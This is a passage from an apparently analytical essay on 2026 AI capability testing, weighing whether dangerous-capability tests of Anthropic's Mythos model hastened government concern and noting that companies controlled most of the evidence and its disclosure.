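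The effect of tests is hard to separate from the effect of stronger models. A test can reveal a dangerous ability only if the model has it, so alarming test results and impressive models tend to appear together. Bessent credited the model, speaking in May of "a step change in the power of one large language model", as Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime* quotes him, and did not mention a test. If Anthropic had put Mythos on sale without testing it, officials would probably have learned of its abilities from the first serious attacks. On this view, the government would have become concerned anyway, and the tests brought that forward by some months, which could matter a great deal to a bank or a hospital. By the same reasoning, tests as careful as those of 2026 might have achieved little in 2023, when models had fewer dangerous abilities to find.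 RAND's study of biological attacks, for example, found no measurable effect.

Finally, companies produced most of the evidence of 2026 and decided when to release it. Anthropic tested Mythos, told officials about it and chose which firms could use it. This made it a partner of the government it was suing, while it was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon's position was even more awkward, because it invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models. The British institute's staff ran their own tests and also found a marked improvement, which removes much of the reasonable suspicion that Anthropic was marketing its model. The incidents of the summer had no such independent check. The public knows about them because the companies disclosed them, and a company that had not done so might not have received a letter from Brussels.
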